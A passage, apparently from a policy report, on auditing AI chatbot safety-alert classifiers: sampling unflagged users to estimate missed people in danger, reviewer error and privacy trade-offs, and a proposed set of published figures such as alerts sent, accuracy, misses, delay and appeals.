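In the example, the classifier leaves 988,665 users unflagged, and 150 of them are in danger. If reviewers read the messages of 10,000 unflagged users chosen at random, they would find about 1.5 people in danger on average:

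10,000 × 150 ÷ 988,665 ≈ 1.5

About one time in five they would find nobody, and the company might conclude that it had missed no one. If they found two, the best estimate would be about 200 missed people, but the true number could plausibly range from 24 to more than 700.

The company can do better by using the classifier's scores. Most missed people probably scored just below the threshold, so reviewers can read more conversations from users in that range. Suppose 20,000 unflagged users scored close to the threshold and include 135 of the 150 people in danger, while the other 968,665 include the remaining 15. Reviewers could read conversations from 5,000 users in each group.

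| | Near the threshold | All other unflagged users |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 20,000 | 968,665 |
| In danger | 135 | 15 |
| Users whose messages reviewers read | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| People in danger they would expect to find | About 34 | Fewer than 0.1 |
| People each find represents | 4 | About 194 |

Reviewers now find about 34 people instead of 1.5 by reading the same number of users' messages. Because they read a quarter of the first group, the company multiplies the 34 by four and estimates that it missed about 135 people in that group, plus or minus 40. It can use those conversations to improve the classifier or decide whether to lower the threshold.

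The company would still know almost nothing about the second group. Reviewers would find nobody in danger there about 93% of the time, and the company could then say only that the group probably contained fewer than about 580 people in danger. This is a serious gap because the people who score lowest write most indirectly, such as a child who mentions violence at home while asking about homework. Sampling near the threshold is a poor way to find cases the classifier cannot recognise at all, though it is good for finding narrow misses.

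Reviewers' mistakes matter even more here than with flagged messages. If reviewers wrongly judged 1% of safe users to be in danger, a random sample of 10,000 would produce about 100 false positives and 1.5 real cases, and the company would estimate that it had missed about 10,000 people. Several clinicians would need to agree on each case before the company counted it. Some doubt would remain even then, because clinicians often disagreed on the related task described earlier.

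The loss of privacy would be considerable, because a stranger would read what the 10,000 people wrote even though nearly all of them would be safe and no software had flagged their messages. Weekly samples would almost double the number of people whose messages reviewers read, while four samples a year would add only about 7%. OpenAI says its Trusted Contact reviewers see only flagged conversations, so it would have to change that promise before having them read a sample.

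A company could ask users for permission, although those who agreed might differ from those who refused. It could have a slower, more capable model read the sample first and pass only the doubtful conversations to reviewers. Reviewers would then not read most users' conversations, but they would not find anyone both models had missed. Reviewers who found someone in danger would have to treat that person like anyone else the software had flagged. A sample drawn from last month's conversations would be easier to organise, but anyone in danger would get help a month late.

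### A minimum set of figures

An outsider could judge an alert system reasonably well from five figures. Companies have published some of these figures in part, mostly for other kinds of warning.

| Figure | What the company should explain | Closest published example |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts sent | How many people they concerned, and how many users had a recipient | Meta's 19,000 emergency referrals in a year |
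| Share judged correct on follow-up | Who judged them, and how many could not be followed up | Amazon's 4,376 confirmed reports out of 1,098,047 |
| Estimated misses | The range of uncertainty and the sampling method | Apparently none |
| Delay | Time from the first worrying message to the alert | OpenAI's target of under an hour, but no results |
| Appeals and reversals | The number of decisions as well as appeals | Anthropic's 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversed bans |

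None of these companies appears to publish even the number of alerts it sends to parents or trusted contacts.

A company can easily distort the share of correct alerts by accident. It would probably ask parents whether an alert had been right, and parents whose child was in real danger may be more willing to answer than parents who were frightened for nothing. Suppose 71% of alerts are correct, and 40% of parents reply after a correct alert but only 20% after a false one. Then 83% of the replies would be about correct alerts. The company should publish the response rate too, and could phone a random sample of the parents who did not reply.

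The company should also publish the share of correct alerts beside its estimate of how many people the alerts missed. In the earlier table of thresholds, the strictest setting had the highest share of correct alerts but missed nearly twice as many people as the middle one. A company that published only the share of correct alerts would have a reason to choose the strictest setting.

An average is not enough to describe delays. If 90 alerts arrive within an hour and ten take three days, the average is about eight hours, even though no alert took close to eight hours. The company could also report the share that arrived within an hour and how long the slowest tenth took. It should measure each delay from the first message that reviewers later judged worrying, rather than from the flag.

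Most companies would have to create an appeals process before they could count appeals. A teenager whose mother receives a false alert has no ban to overturn, but she could ask the company to mark the alert as wrong and to tell her mother so. The company could then publish how often it agreed to such requests.

California could collect most of these figures without seeing any conversations, but the legislature would first have to change the rule that limits SB 243 reports to the listed items. Until then, a company could include the figures in the public summary of its SB 1119 audit, which has no such limit.
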